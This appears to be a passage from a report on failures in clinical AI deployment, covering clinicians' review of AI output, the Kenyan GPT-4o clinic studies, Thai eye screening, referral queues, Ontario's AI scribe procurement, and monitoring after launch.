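5. The clinician keeps checking as carefully as before when the AI improves.

If all of these are true, few errors should reach patients. How few depends on the detection rate, which is the share of wrong outputs that reviewers catch:

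errors that get through = wrong outputs × (1 − detection rate)

If 50 of 1,000 outputs are wrong and reviewers catch 80% of the errors, 10 get through. The premises are reasons to expect a detection rate that high, but the rate could be lower if any of them is weak.

### Seeing every output, with time to check it

*Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* describes "human-on-the-loop" tools, which act before a clinician has seen anything, with staff overseeing them afterwards. For example, software might answer patients' routine messages and leave a nurse to read some of the replies later. Some risk scores also go unreviewed. A nurse sees the patients who set off an alert, but she may never look at the score of a patient who stayed below the threshold, so she can't correct the model when it misses someone.

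A hospital can deal with part of this problem by requiring a signature before any note, order or report takes effect. It can also have staff examine a random sample of patients who set off no alert. The sample would show how often the model misses patients, but a 5% sample would include only about 5% of the patients it missed.

Checking also takes time, possibly as much as the software saves. *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation* describes a trial at Kyoto University Hospital in 2025. Seventeen doctors in the eye department wrote discharge summaries and referrals for six simulated patients, some by correcting a language model's drafts and others from scratch. Correcting a draft summary took about 59 seconds less than writing one, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 151 seconds less to 32 seconds more. Referrals took longer with a draft. The trial was too small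 to rule out a useful saving, but a hospital that books more patients because it expects to save time may leave doctors too little time to check the drafts.

Reviewers may also lack the information to challenge an output. *The Misguided Expectations of Human Overseers in AI in Healthcare* argues that not all clinicians are able to rebut an AI's results, and that expecting them to do so turns a complex ethical problem into an individual responsibility. Abulibdeh and colleagues (2026), in *Who's really in the loop?*, call human review more symbolic than protective, partly because constraints at work prevent clinicians from questioning outputs properly.

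A clinician can catch many errors without understanding the software. In one set of Kenyan clinics, a language model read "FGC" in a note as "female genital circumcision", when the clinician had meant "fair general condition". It also flagged a blood-oxygen reading of 95% as abnormal, though this is normal at Nairobi's altitude of about 1,800 metres. Local clinicians could recognise both mistakes immediately. But the same clinics also provide the best evidence of how many errors reviewers let through.

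### Language-model advice in Kenyan clinics

The 16 clinics belong to Penda Health, a private network in and around Nairobi. Most of their patients see clinical officers, who are licensed to diagnose and prescribe but are not doctors. From July to September 2024, an officer could press a button in the electronic record to send the patient's details, with the name removed, to GPT-4o and receive comments on the diagnosis, tests and treatment. According to *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, the tool's most detailed option returned several paragraphs. Officers used the tool in 36,670 of 78,366 consultations.

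This arrangement satisfied two of the premises by design, since the officer had asked for the advice and had full authority to ignore it. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), trained Kenyan doctors reviewed 1,469 consultations in which officers used the detailed option. The reviewers rated 37 of the 115 actively harmful recommendations as major safety concerns and 78 as minor. Officers included 67 of the 115 in the final record, 25 fully and 42 partly, and did not act on the other 48.

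The detection rate was therefore 48 out of 115, or 42%, about half the 80% in the example above. In one case, an officer rejected unsafe advice and made the correct diagnosis and referral. In another, the officer followed a harmful recommendation and prescribed an inappropriate antibiotic.

The tool also helped the officers reduce some existing risks. Before they consulted it, 547 of the 1,469 notes (37%) raised a safety concern, most often an inappropriate medicine. The paper's detailed results show that the existing risk was fully removed in 67 consultations and partly removed in 51, although its abstract describes the risk in all 118 as "fully mitigated". In another 362 consultations, the officer continued with a potentially harmful plan despite helpful guidance from the tool.

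Agweyu and colleagues calculate that officers followed 58% of the harmful advice but only 22% of the beneficial advice. A simpler explanation than a preference for bad advice is that officers could often "follow" harmful advice by changing nothing, whereas beneficial advice usually requires a change of plan. When the researchers re-examined the major concerns, they found that most involved an omission, such as endorsing a wrong test or treatment already in the officer's notes. They also found that many of the concerns were matters of judgement, and that a single reviewer had contributed 10 of the 37.

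In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) tested a revised tool at the same clinics between April and July 2025. The tool used a newer release of GPT-4o, with instructions based on Kenyan treatment guidelines. It ran automatically as the clinical officer filled in the record and showed a green, yellow or red signal. They randomly assigned 103 officers to work with or without the tool, enrolled 9,691 patients and analysed the results for 9,347.

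The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, an unplanned move to higher-level care, and safety events such as a missed diagnosis or death. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinical officers had the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose officers did not. After adjustment for clinic and officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment probably reversed the direction of the difference because the groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic had 329 patients in the tool group and 24 in the other.

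There were 33 serious adverse events, made up of 27 hospital admissions and 6 deaths. Independent reviewers attributed none of them to the tool.

### Why harmful advice and a neutral trial are compatible

The two studies tested different versions of the tool, and the second version may have been safer. A panel in the trial judged 42 of 1,000 outputs (4.2%) at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. However, all 1,000 came from consultations with a red signal, so this rate is not comparable with the earlier 7.8%.

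The trial could easily have shown no difference even if the tool had not improved. Most harmful advice does not lead to an injury, and follow-up of the patients in the earlier review found no resulting adverse outcomes. If harmful advice entered the record as often in the trial as in the review (67 per 1,469 consultations), it would have affected about 214 of the 4,693 patients in the tool group. If one in 100 of those patients had a treatment failure as a result, there would be two extra failures on top of the roughly 100 expected anyway, which is too small a difference for a trial of this size to detect.

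Suppose instead that the advice caused a failure in one in ten of those patients, or 21 in all. The trial estimated that the tool's overall effect was between 13 fewer failures and 1 more per 1,000 patients, or between about 61 fewer and 5 more among 4,693 patients. An extra 21 failures would fit that range only if the tool had also prevented at least 16 others. This is possible, because a trial measures the net effect, and reviewers judged that officers with the tool recorded more appropriate diagnoses and treatment plans.

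The trial also leaves the rate of rare, severe injuries uncertain. The researchers sized it to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%. If none of 4,693 patients suffers a particular kind of injury, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,560 (three divided by the number of patients, a standard approximation). At that rate, the 78,366 consultations the clinics handled in three months of 2024 would lead to about 50 such injuries. Agweyu and colleagues cite simulations suggesting that detecting modest differences in rare events would take more than 100,000 patients.

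The trial also shows that officers often responded poorly to sound advice. Of the 1,000 outputs with a red signal, the panel rated 918 as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232, and the panel considered their response clinically justified in only 284. Only 82 outputs received a lower rating, so at least 634 of the 716 unjustified responses were to sound advice. Under-reliance was therefore much more common than acceptance of unsafe advice. A typical consultation lasted 11 minutes with or without the tool, which leaves little time to reconsider a plan.

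### Whether people and AI make different mistakes

Human review works best when the AI's errors fall in cases that clinicians find easy. Clinicians who make a mistake in 20% of cases when working alone can be expected to catch 80% of the AI's errors only if those errors are no more common in the cases that clinicians find difficult.

Suppose 27% of cases are hard, and clinicians get 60% of the hard cases and 5% of the easy ones wrong. Their overall error rate is about 20%. If 40 of the AI's 50 errors are in hard cases, clinicians will miss about 24 of those and perhaps one of the other ten. About 25 errors get through, compared with 10 if the AI's errors had been spread evenly across all cases. Clinicians can miss even more when they see the AI's answer, as the experiments on automation bias showed.

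*Developing, purchasing, implementing and monitoring AI tools in radiology*, a 2024 statement by five radiology societies, notes that recent studies cast doubt on the idea that the reader and the AI will catch each other's mistakes. The Kenyan review shows one reason. The model worked from the officer's own notes, so an omission or a wrong plan in them could shape its advice. When the advice then supported the plan, the officer had even less reason to reconsider it.

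Experiments outside medicine support the same conclusion. Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed 106 experiments from many fields that compared people alone, AI alone and people working with AI. According to *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?*, the combination did on average 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. If people and AI regularly corrected each other's mistakes, the combination should usually have done better than either alone.

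A defender of human review can reply that comparing a clinician who uses AI with whichever of the two does better alone is often the wrong comparison. A patient who would otherwise see a clinician without AI needs to know whether AI improves that clinician's decisions. In the same review, people with AI outperformed people alone in 85% of the studies, by an average of 0.64 standard deviations. This is a good argument for giving clinicians AI, but weaker support for the claim that their review makes AI safe, because AI can improve the average decision while the clinician still accepts many of its errors.

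The evidence on clinicians working with language models is less clear. Wang, Zhang and colleagues pooled the available studies in a 2026 meta-analysis, *Human-large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*. According to Sebin and Karaman Sebin's summary, it found potential benefits that depend on the task, with substantial uncertainty across outcomes. A hospital therefore can't assume that if clinicians and a model work well together on one task, such as diagnosis, they will also do so on another, such as prescribing.

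### Authority and the other conditions for oversight

The Kenyan officers were free to overrule the tool, so authority alone doesn't make a reviewer effective. Reviewers can also have less authority in practice than they do formally. Radiologists in Kim and colleagues' study felt legally compelled to follow up doubtful findings, though they were presumably allowed to dismiss them.

As *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* explains, Article 26(2) of the EU's AI Act requires an institution that uses a system to assign oversight of it to someone with the necessary competence and training as well as the authority. But that person depends on software that someone else designed and that they cannot independently verify. Often the institution cannot verify it either.

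*Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* argues that institutions must name the person responsible for a review and state when it takes place, what information the reviewer has, which decisions the reviewer can reverse and how the reviewer records the result. Without these details, a review may satisfy the rules while leaving the AI's influence almost unchanged.

Van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen proposed a similar standard in 2026. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* lists their four conditions for effective review:

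- knowledge of the system
- time to assess its outputs
- authority to challenge its recommendations
- practical ability to intervene

A doctor may have the authority to cancel an AI-drafted prescription but lack the ability, because they see it only after the pharmacy has dispensed the tablets. The three researchers want hospitals to provide for all four conditions from a system's purchase until its retirement, so that safety does not depend on individual vigilance.

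A hospital can check these conditions before launch, for instance by timing a proper review and comparing that with the time allowed on the rota. This makes them more useful than a general instruction to keep a human in the loop. They are probably not enough, because a clinician who meets all four can make the same mistake as the AI or gradually stop looking for errors.

The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) describes an argument by W. Nicholson Price II, a law professor at the University of Michigan, that current oversight relies too heavily on individual clinicians to use each recommendation safely. He urges policymakers to reduce that reliance. The Kenyan results partly support him, because most of the harmful advice reached the record. But officers also declined to act on 48 harmful recommendations, so removing their review without adding another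 safeguard would probably have made care less safe.

### Vigilance when errors become rare

Suppose a hospital's model makes 50 errors per 1,000 outputs and reviewers catch 80% of them, so ten get through. The hospital then replaces it with a model that makes 10 errors per 1,000. If reviewers still caught 80%, only two would get through. But reviewers who rarely find an error may check less carefully, and if they caught only 30%, seven would get through. The number of errors that get past review would then fall by only 30%, even though the new model makes one-fifth as many.

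| Model | Errors per 1,000 outputs | Share caught | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50 | 80% | 10 |
| Much better, same vigilance | 10 | 80% | 2 |
| Much better, less vigilance | 10 | 30% | 7 |
| Moderately better, less vigilance | 20 | 30% | 14 |

The last row shows that a moderately better model could leave patients worse off. With the old model, 10 errors per 1,000 got past the reviewers. If the new model makes 20, reviewers would have to catch at least half of them to match that result. If it makes 10, it could not do worse than the old one even if nobody checked its output. Reduced vigilance therefore matters most when a model is good enough that reviewers trust it but still makes more errors than used to get past them.

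The fall from 80% to 30% is an assumption. To measure the effect, researchers would have to give similar reviewers the same kinds of error at different frequencies. In the mammography experiments by Dratsch and colleagues and by Taib and colleagues, every reader saw the same proportion of AI errors, so neither experiment shows how detection changes as errors become rarer.

Better models may also reduce clinicians' vigilance by writing more convincingly. Sánchez considers it plausible that fluent, confident text makes automation bias more likely, but found no direct test of this among the studies reviewed.

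A hospital can monitor whether its clinicians are reviewing AI output less carefully. *ESR Essentials*, a guide for radiologists who use AI to outline organs or tumours on scans, suggests tracking how closely the AI's outline matches the final one and how long the radiologist spends adjusting it. If the outlines match more closely and radiologists spend less time adjusting them while the model stays the same, automation bias may be the cause. An easier mix of scans could produce the same pattern, so the hospital would still need a second reader to check a sample.

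A more direct method is to plant known errors among the outputs and count how many the reviewers catch. This measures the detection rate and keeps reviewers used to finding mistakes. But the planted errors must resemble the model's real ones, and the software must remove any that reviewers miss before they can affect a patient.

### Withholding advice and choosing what to review

If clinicians cannot reliably catch wrong AI advice, developers can try to hide some of it from them. *Artificial intelligence suppression as a strategy to mitigate artificial intelligence automation bias* (Wang, Ding and colleagues, 2023) tested this idea on knee injuries. Forty clinicians examined MRI scans of 200 anterior cruciate ligaments, with and without AI, and judged whether each ligament was torn. AI improved their performance overall, but automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the mistakes they made with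 it.

The researchers then used a statistical model to estimate when the AI's output was likely to correct a clinician and when it was likely to mislead one. They identified a range of outputs that were more likely to mislead clinicians, and estimated that withholding the AI's advice in that range would reduce automation bias by 41.7%. This is an estimate for one narrow diagnosis, and it may not apply to other kinds of scan or to clinicians who know that the software sometimes withholds its opinion.

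Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026), in *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, use a second model to decide which of the first model's predictions to withhold from clinicians. They were concerned that predictions may be less accurate for some groups of patients and that clinicians who rely on them could reinforce the resulting bias. They report that withholding poor predictions can improve the joint performance of people and AI. When a prediction is withheld, the clinician decides unaided, so the patient benefits only if the clinician decides better without the prediction than with it.

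*Beyond Benchmarks* proposes that a hospital predict how likely the AI is to succeed on each case, then reject outputs that will probably be wrong, accept those that are clearly likely to be right, and send only borderline ones to a person. Clinicians would no longer review every output, but they could concentrate on the borderline ones.

Whether this is safer depends on how well the hospital can predict the AI's errors. The much better model makes 10 errors per 1,000 outputs. Suppose reviewers check only the 100 most doubtful outputs. If these contain eight of the errors, reviewers will find mistakes often enough that they might again catch 80%. About two of the eight would reach patients, along with the two nobody reviewed, for a total of about four instead of seven. But if the 100 contain only three of the errors, seven go straight to patients and the total rises to about eight. The AI's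 own expressions of doubt may be a poor basis for choosing the 100, since none of the systems in ClinEdge expressed uncertainty about the cases they failed.

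## Failures of workflow, capacity, purchasing and monitoring

A hospital's choices about how to use its staff, such as asking clinicians to review only the most doubtful outputs, can make care worse even when the model is right and the clinician acts sensibly. Suppose software correctly finds diabetic eye disease in a photograph of a patient's eye, and a nurse refers the patient the same day. If the referral goes to an inbox that nobody checks, the patient may lose her sight, but her case would still count as a success on measures of accuracy and reliance.

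A system failure like this can start in the clinic's workflow, a shortage of appointments, how a health service buys software, or what happens to the software after launch.

### Eye screening in Thai clinics

*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) documents a workflow failure in Thailand. The researchers observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics that were trying out Google software that checks images for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness if not caught early.

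Thailand's health ministry aimed to screen the eyes of 60% of people with diabetes every year, but the country had only about 200 retinal specialists for around 4.5 million patients, according to *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, a 2020 article in MIT Technology Review. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to a specialist elsewhere. Beede and colleagues describe how nurses often emailed normal-looking images in batches covering several weeks, then waited another week or two for the results. Most nurses felt able to recognise an abnormal retina but could not grade the severity of the disease. The AI could, in principle, give a result in less than ten minutes, with an accuracy above 90%.

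Google had trained the model on high-quality scans and designed it to reject any image below a set quality. In the clinics, nurses photographed dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of the images. Staff told these patients to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was difficult for people who had no car or could not easily take time off work. Some nurses believed the rejected images showed no disease, and they lost time trying to retake or edit them. The software also had to upload each image over the internet. One nurse described patients who had waited since 6 a.m. at a clinic that screened only ten people in the first two hours.

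The share of patients affected was probably higher than the share of images, because screening usually covers both eyes. When the system rejects 20% of images and one rejection is enough for a referral, about 20% of patients need the extra journey if a patient's two images always fail together, and 36% if they fail independently.

A cautious model should abstain from reading a blurred photograph, as this one did by rejecting the image. The nurses were also working as well as the room and the schedule allowed. The weak point was the rule that referred patients to an eye specialist whenever the software could not read their images. *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020) reports that the team changed the study protocol so that eye specialists first reviewed the rejected images alongside the patients' medical records. Beede says this reduced unnecessary travel, missed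 work and anxiety, but gives no figures. The remedy required no change to the model, which supports placing the failure at the system level.

Some of the rejections may have been unnecessary, because a specialist who knows the clinic's camera and lighting can sometimes read an image that the software rejects. In that case, the quality cut-off was too strict for the setting, which is a system-level issue, as it is with any other threshold.

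*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) reported the Thai programme's accuracy two years later, using data from 7,651 patients screened at nine primary-care sites between December 2018 and March 2020. For sight-threatening disease, the software's sensitivity was 91.4%, compared with 84.8% for the retina specialists who reread the images. Specificity was about 95% for both. The model was therefore detecting more sight-threatening disease than the specialists at about the time that nurses were struggling with rejected photographs and slow connections.

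These results are for AI backed up by a regional specialist who reread every image, whereas an ordinary rollout is meant to save that specialist's time. The study also had no comparison group without AI and did not report whether fewer people lost their sight. Veeva's *Expansion of Integrated AI Solution for Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Thailand* lists a larger trial designed to compare AI with manual screening in 34,500 people.

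Google (2025) reported that the software had been used for more than 600,000 screenings worldwide, and Google has announced that its partners aim to provide 6 million screenings in India and Thailand over ten years. Accuracy does not seem to limit the software's value. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, a 2025 study, found a sensitivity of 97.0% for the severe stages of the disease. But screening protects sight only if patients reach treatment, and *Referral uptake after diabetic retinopathy screening with artificial intelligence-assisted care pathways*, a 2026 review, notes that too few patients with a positive result attend their referral.

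Two randomised trials show that a better workflow can increase attendance. In Rwanda, researchers randomly assigned 275 patients who needed a referral to hear the AI's result immediately or to wait for a human grader. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* reports that 51.5% of those who heard immediately attended the referral, compared with 39.6% of those who waited. The difference was only just statistically significant, and nearly half the patients in the faster group still did not attend. In the ACCESS trial of young people with diabetes, all of those offered an AI eye examination during their diabetes appointment completed it, while only 22% completed an eye examination after a conventional referral, according to *The AI-Augmented Ophthalmologist for chronic ocular diseases*. Both trials measured attendance rather than eyesight.

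Wealthier health systems have had trouble with eye screening too. *Implementation of artificial intelligence in healthcare in Aotearoa New Zealand* (Dobson, Jin and Whittaker, 2026) describes an attempt to use AI to give Pacific peoples faster access to eye screening. The project ran into a range of difficulties, although many people had considered it a straightforward use of AI.

### Referrals that exceed capacity

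Even if every referred patient in Thailand attended, the retinal specialists could not see them all. Screening 60% of 4.5 million people means 2.7 million screenings a year. In Raumviboonsuk and colleagues' study, 31.5% of patients were referred for disease, unreadable images or poor vision. At that rate, the programme would produce about 850,000 referrals a year, or roughly 17 per retinal specialist every working day. General eye doctors could take many of them, but the specialists also have existing patients to treat.

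A smaller example shows how such a shortage develops. An eye clinic can see 50 referrals a week and receives 45. The screening programme lowers its threshold to catch more disease, and referrals rise to 60. The queue then grows by 10 patients a week:

queue = (referrals per week − appointments per week) × weeks

After 12 weeks, 120 people are waiting. At 50 appointments a week, a new patient waits 2.4 weeks if the clinic sees people in order of arrival.

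People may not notice at first, because the clinic is busy but functioning. Suppose that 6 of the 60 weekly referrals are urgent and need an appointment within a week. After five weeks the wait reaches one week, and from then on the urgent patients miss their deadline. The old threshold would also have caught some of these patients, so the change has made their care worse.

The table shows what happens over the following 12 weeks if managers act once the queue has reached 120.

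| Action | Referrals per week | Appointments per week | Queue at week 24 | Wait for a new patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 50 | 240 | 4.8 weeks |
| Restore the old threshold | 45 | 50 | 60 | 1.2 weeks |
| Add 10 appointments | 60 | 60 | 120 | 2 weeks |
| Add 20 appointments | 60 | 70 | 0 | None |

Restoring the old threshold shrinks the queue by only five patients a week, so a queue that took 12 weeks to build takes 24 to clear. Adding just enough appointments to match the referrals stops the queue growing but doesn't shorten it.

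Sorting the queue protects urgent patients if the clinic can identify them. If the clinic sees the six urgent referrals first each week, 44 appointments remain for the other 54 patients, whose wait after 12 weeks is about 2.7 weeks instead of 2.4. For many eye conditions, seeing urgent patients sooner is worth this extra delay for the others. But a product that reports only "refer" or "do not refer" gives the clinic nothing to sort by, although its model may have calculated a risk for every patient.

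The lower threshold may still be worth having. If two of the 15 extra referrals each week have treatable disease, the old threshold would have left them undiagnosed until their next screening, perhaps a year later. Finding them justifies a wait of 2.4 weeks if the disease develops slowly, but that wait is unacceptable for a suspected stroke. With no other change, the wait also keeps growing and reaches 10.4 weeks after a year.

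Long queues can also form when average referrals are just under 50 a week, because some weeks bring more patients than others. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, with random arrivals and random appointment lengths, the average number of patients waiting or being seen is r / (1 − r), where r is referrals divided by capacity. With 45 referrals a week the average is 9, with 48 it is 24, and with 49 it is 49. A clinic with fixed appointment times would have shorter queues, but they would lengthen in the same way as referrals approached capacity.

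Sebin and Karaman Sebin therefore recommend that, before launch, organisations estimate how a threshold will affect referrals and workload and decide what delay will trigger a response. The estimate has to include everyone who does the work. They cite a 2023 study by Dahmke and colleagues as showing that sorting alerts before they reach doctors can reduce the number doctors receive while moving the work to someone else. A hospital that counted only doctors' alerts would record this shift as an improvement.

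### Buying AI scribes in Ontario

A buyer can also create a hazard before anyone uses the software with a patient. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (May 2026) examined how the Canadian province chose its approved AI scribes. Supply Ontario, the provincial purchasing agency, ran the competition, consulting the health ministry and two health bodies, OntarioMD and Ontario Health. It approved 20 vendors. Doctors and other health professionals have been able to buy from these vendors since April 2025, and they may also buy from vendors outside the list.

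Supply Ontario sent every vendor the same two recordings of simulated consultations and asked for the notes their systems produced. Medical professionals then compared the notes with the recordings. Twelve of the 20 approved systems recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed. Nine included information nobody had mentioned, such as that the doctor had found no masses or that the patient was to have blood tests. Seventeen missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two notes, and six did so in both. The audit's summary reports inaccuracies for most of the approved vendors, but its detailed findings list at least one kind for all 20.

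Two recordings per vendor are too few to estimate each system's error rate. But if each system produced one note per recording, at least 12 of the 40 notes named the wrong drug, which is a poor result given that the vendors knew they were being tested.

The conditions also favoured the vendors. They generated the notes on their own premises, without a live demonstration, and signed a statement that they had not edited them. A vendor could still have run a recording several times and submitted the best note. If a system made a serious error in half its attempts, four attempts would produce at least one note without such an error about 94% of the time. The Auditor General of Ontario identified this as a risk but did not report that any vendor had done it.

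The evaluators' findings made little difference to the outcome because of how Supply Ontario scored the bids.

| Criterion | Maximum points | Average of approved vendors |
|---|---|---|
| Presence in Ontario | 159 | 136 |
| Data privacy and legal controls | 120 | 83 |
| System security, including audit reports and risk assessments | 93 | 55 |
| Acceptance of the standard contract | 53 | 47 |
| Clinical format, such as note templates and languages | 47 | 43 |
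| Business matters, such as training and price | 28 | 23 |
| Accuracy of the notes | 20 | 12 |
| Controls against bias | 10 | 6 |
| Total | 530 | 405 |

Accuracy was worth 4% of the points and presence in Ontario 30%. A vendor needed 371 points for approval, with no minimum for any single criterion. It could score zero for accuracy, security and bias and still be approved with up to 407 points. A vendor with no points for presence in Ontario would have needed full marks on everything else. On average, the approved vendors lost eight points for inaccurate notes, or 1.5% of the total available.

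Supply Ontario also took vendors' word on security documents. Eleven of the 20 approved vendors supplied no third-party audit report or security certification, and five supplied no assessment of security threats or privacy risks. All of them declared that they held the necessary documents. Supply Ontario likewise accepted the vendors' word that they kept patient data in Canada. It asked them to describe their controls against bias but did not require test results, so a scribe that misunderstands some accents could pass if its vendor described the controls well.

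The audit found a hazard and no injured patient, but the errors in testing were a reason to expect wrong drug names in real records. Review of the notes by doctors is a weaker safeguard than defenders of the purchase might assume. OntarioMD's guidelines told doctors to check each note, but the software did not require them to confirm that they had. In the Kenyan clinics, clinical officers kept more than half of the harmful advice they received.

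A better defence is that no vendor passed the test without an error. If Supply Ontario had required flawless notes, it would have approved nobody, and doctors might have bought scribes that no one had checked. Unapproved tools have their own risks. In September 2024, before the approved list existed, a former employee of an Ontario hospital had used a transcription tool that recorded a meeting about patients and automatically sent the notes to current and former staff. Supply Ontario also had no doctor-written notes to compare with the scribes' notes.

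These arguments justify some tolerance for error, but not a scoring system in which accuracy hardly mattered. A minimum of 15 points out of 20 for accuracy would have excluded at least some vendors, since the average was 12. Supply Ontario agreed to set minimum scores in future AI purchases, though in its reply it mentioned security and privacy but not accuracy. It rejected the auditor's advice to give these criteria more weight, arguing that their combined weight across the mandatory and scored stages was appropriate. But in the mandatory stage, vendors only had to declare that they met the requirements.

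Supply Ontario will also consider live demonstrations and will study whether scribes can require doctors to confirm that they have read each note. A confirmation button would record who approved a note but not whether they had read it carefully, and a hurried doctor could start clicking it out of habit.

The auditor points to England as a better model. NHS guidance from April 2025 tells organisations there to use only scribes registered with the medicines regulator as medical devices. She gives no evidence that the rule has reduced errors, and the cases Healthwatch England collected also came from the NHS.

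### Software updates

However carefully a buyer tests an AI system before purchase, the results apply only to the version tested. Li and colleagues (2026), as summarised by Sebin and Karaman Sebin, found that 44.9% of the radiology AI devices they studied, all approved by the US Food and Drug Administration, had undergone software-version updates. They also found links between software defects, recalls and reports of adverse events.

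An update can mean that a hospital's own validation no longer applies, even if the hospital changes nothing. Updates are often improvements, so the 44.9% is not a failure rate. For example, the screening programme might have chosen a threshold of 0.6 using version 4 of its image reader, which sent the clinic 45 patients a week. If version 5 ranks patients slightly better but also gives somewhat higher scores, 60 patients a week might exceed 0.6. The vendor could truthfully describe version 5 as more accurate, because its AUROC is higher, but the queue would start to grow by 10 a week.

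A hospital can prepare for an update by keeping a fixed set of its own past cases and running the old and new versions on them before it switches. It should compare the number of patients above the threshold as well as the accuracy. It also needs a contract that requires the vendor to announce updates, and a way to return to the old version. Many of the records that could reveal a bad update are incomplete. Sebin and Karaman Sebin report that version changes and safety events are poorly linked over the life of a device, and they want every incident report to name the version. If reports omit the version, an investigator who finds ten similar errors cannot tell whether they began with the latest release.

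Leaving software unchanged also has risks, because a model can drift without updates, as the VA's risk score did. Sebin and Karaman Sebin therefore propose retesting in proportion to the size of each change, so that a hospital need not repeat its full validation after a minor interface change.

### Oversight after launch

Testing each update does not reveal problems that develop between updates, so somebody has to keep monitoring the software in use. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, November 2026) reports on a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments, which suggests that many projects make no formal provision for this. Nearly all had involved doctors in development and testing, but none reported a formal mechanism for clinicians to oversee the software after launch. The reviewers proposed a six-point checklist that runs from design to maintenance.

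Yesil concludes that monitoring after launch was "entirely absent", which goes further than the finding. A study can omit oversight that the hospital had in place, particularly if the researchers were writing about accuracy. The sample is also small. Even if the twelve studies were a random sample of all deployments, finding no formal oversight in any of them would be compatible with about one deployment in five having it. Yesil does not name the review or its authors, so a reader cannot check how they selected the studies or what they counted as formal.

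Some hospitals do monitor their models. Vanderbilt, for example, compares predicted and observed readmissions every month. But statistical checks and oversight by clinicians catch different problems. The monthly comparison can show that predictions have become too high, which no individual nurse would notice. It would miss a clinic's lighting causing the software to reject every fifth photograph, because a rejected photograph produces no prediction to compare. The Thai nurses knew about that problem from the start, and the researchers learned of it by visiting and asking them.

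A hospital therefore needs both kinds of monitoring. The clinical part could be as simple as a button for reporting a bad output, a named person who reads the reports weekly, and a rule about when that person can switch the software off. The named person matters most, because staff will probably stop sending reports if nobody has the job of reading them.

### Evidence that governance reduces harm

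A 2026 review by Wang, Freeman and Magrabi, cited by Sebin and Karaman Sebin, found 77 frameworks for governing AI in healthcare organisations. Many were impractical to apply or lacked comprehensive oversight, and the reviewers called for research on what governance achieves. According to Sebin and Karaman Sebin, there is limited evidence that governance processes reduce harm to patients.

The evidence is better for some specific changes, such as giving results immediately in Rwanda or changing the care-management model's target, than for governance as a whole. Neither finding shows that hospitals with an AI committee, a checklist or a purchasing standard injure fewer patients than hospitals without one.

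Comparing hospitals with and without governance measures would be misleading. Hospitals with an AI committee are likely to be larger and better funded, and they may record more incidents because somebody is looking for them. A fairer test would be to introduce the same AI product at many hospitals and randomly choose which ones also adopt the governance measures from the start.

The choice of outcome would decide whether such a trial was feasible. If 4% of signed notes contained a wrong drug and the measures halved this to 2%, a trial would need about 1,140 notes in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standards. If the outcome were instead a serious injury, and the measures reduced it from 1 in 10,000 patients to 1 in 20,000, the trial would need about 470,000 patients in each group. Randomising whole hospitals would raise both figures, because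 patients and notes at the same hospital resemble one another. Researchers can therefore realistically test the effect of governance on wrong drug names, waiting times and missed referrals, but they would have to infer its effect on injuries from those results.

Sebin and Karaman Sebin argue that hospitals should not wait for such evidence before adopting safeguards. This is reasonable for measures that need few resources and whose effect can be predicted with little more than arithmetic, such as comparing expected referrals with available appointments. The case is weaker for measures that take a lot of staff time or keep a useful tool from patients for months. Safety rules can also cause failures, as the original Thai rule on unreadable images did.

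## How failures at different levels combine

A hospital may add a second reader or a new safety rule to catch mistakes that its other safeguards miss. How much protection this adds depends on whether the new safeguard still works when the others fail. Failures at the model, interaction and system levels can combine in five main ways, and one event may involve several of them.

### Five forms of combination

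In propagation, an error passes every later check. A patient tells her doctor that she has started taking a blood thinner, and the AI scribe leaves it out of the note. The doctor signs the note without noticing. Two weeks later, before an operation, a nurse checks the surgical medication list against the note, and they match because a clerk copied the list from the note. The surgeon operates, and the patient bleeds heavily. Comparing the two documents could not have revealed the error, but asking the patient what she was taking probably would have.

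Amplification occurs when one failure makes another more likely. For example, a risk score might flag 80% of the deteriorating patients on a ward. If nurses respond to 90% of these correct alerts, 72% of deteriorating patients get prompt help. The hospital then lowers the threshold, and the score flags 95% of them. But the lower threshold also produces more false alarms, and nurses start responding to only half of the correct alerts, so the share of deteriorating patients who get prompt help falls to about 48%. This differs from error propagation because the alerts that the nurses ignore are correct.

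Masking occurs when staff correct a model's errors without reporting them, so nobody repairs the model. For example, a dosing tool on a children's ward recommends too much of an antibiotic for small babies. An experienced pharmacist notices and reduces the dose by hand several times a week. No baby is injured and nobody files a report, so the vendor has no reason to change the tool. When the pharmacist goes on leave, her replacement accepts a recommended dose and a baby suffers kidney damage.

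In the Kenyan review, the tool gave harmful advice in 7.8% of the reviewed consultations. Clinical officers masked some of these failures by rejecting the advice, so an auditor who read only the final records would have found harmful advice in 4.6%. The officers were right to reject it, but the developer needs to know what they rejected to fix the tool. A hospital can get this information by asking staff to log each correction, provided that logging takes only a few seconds.

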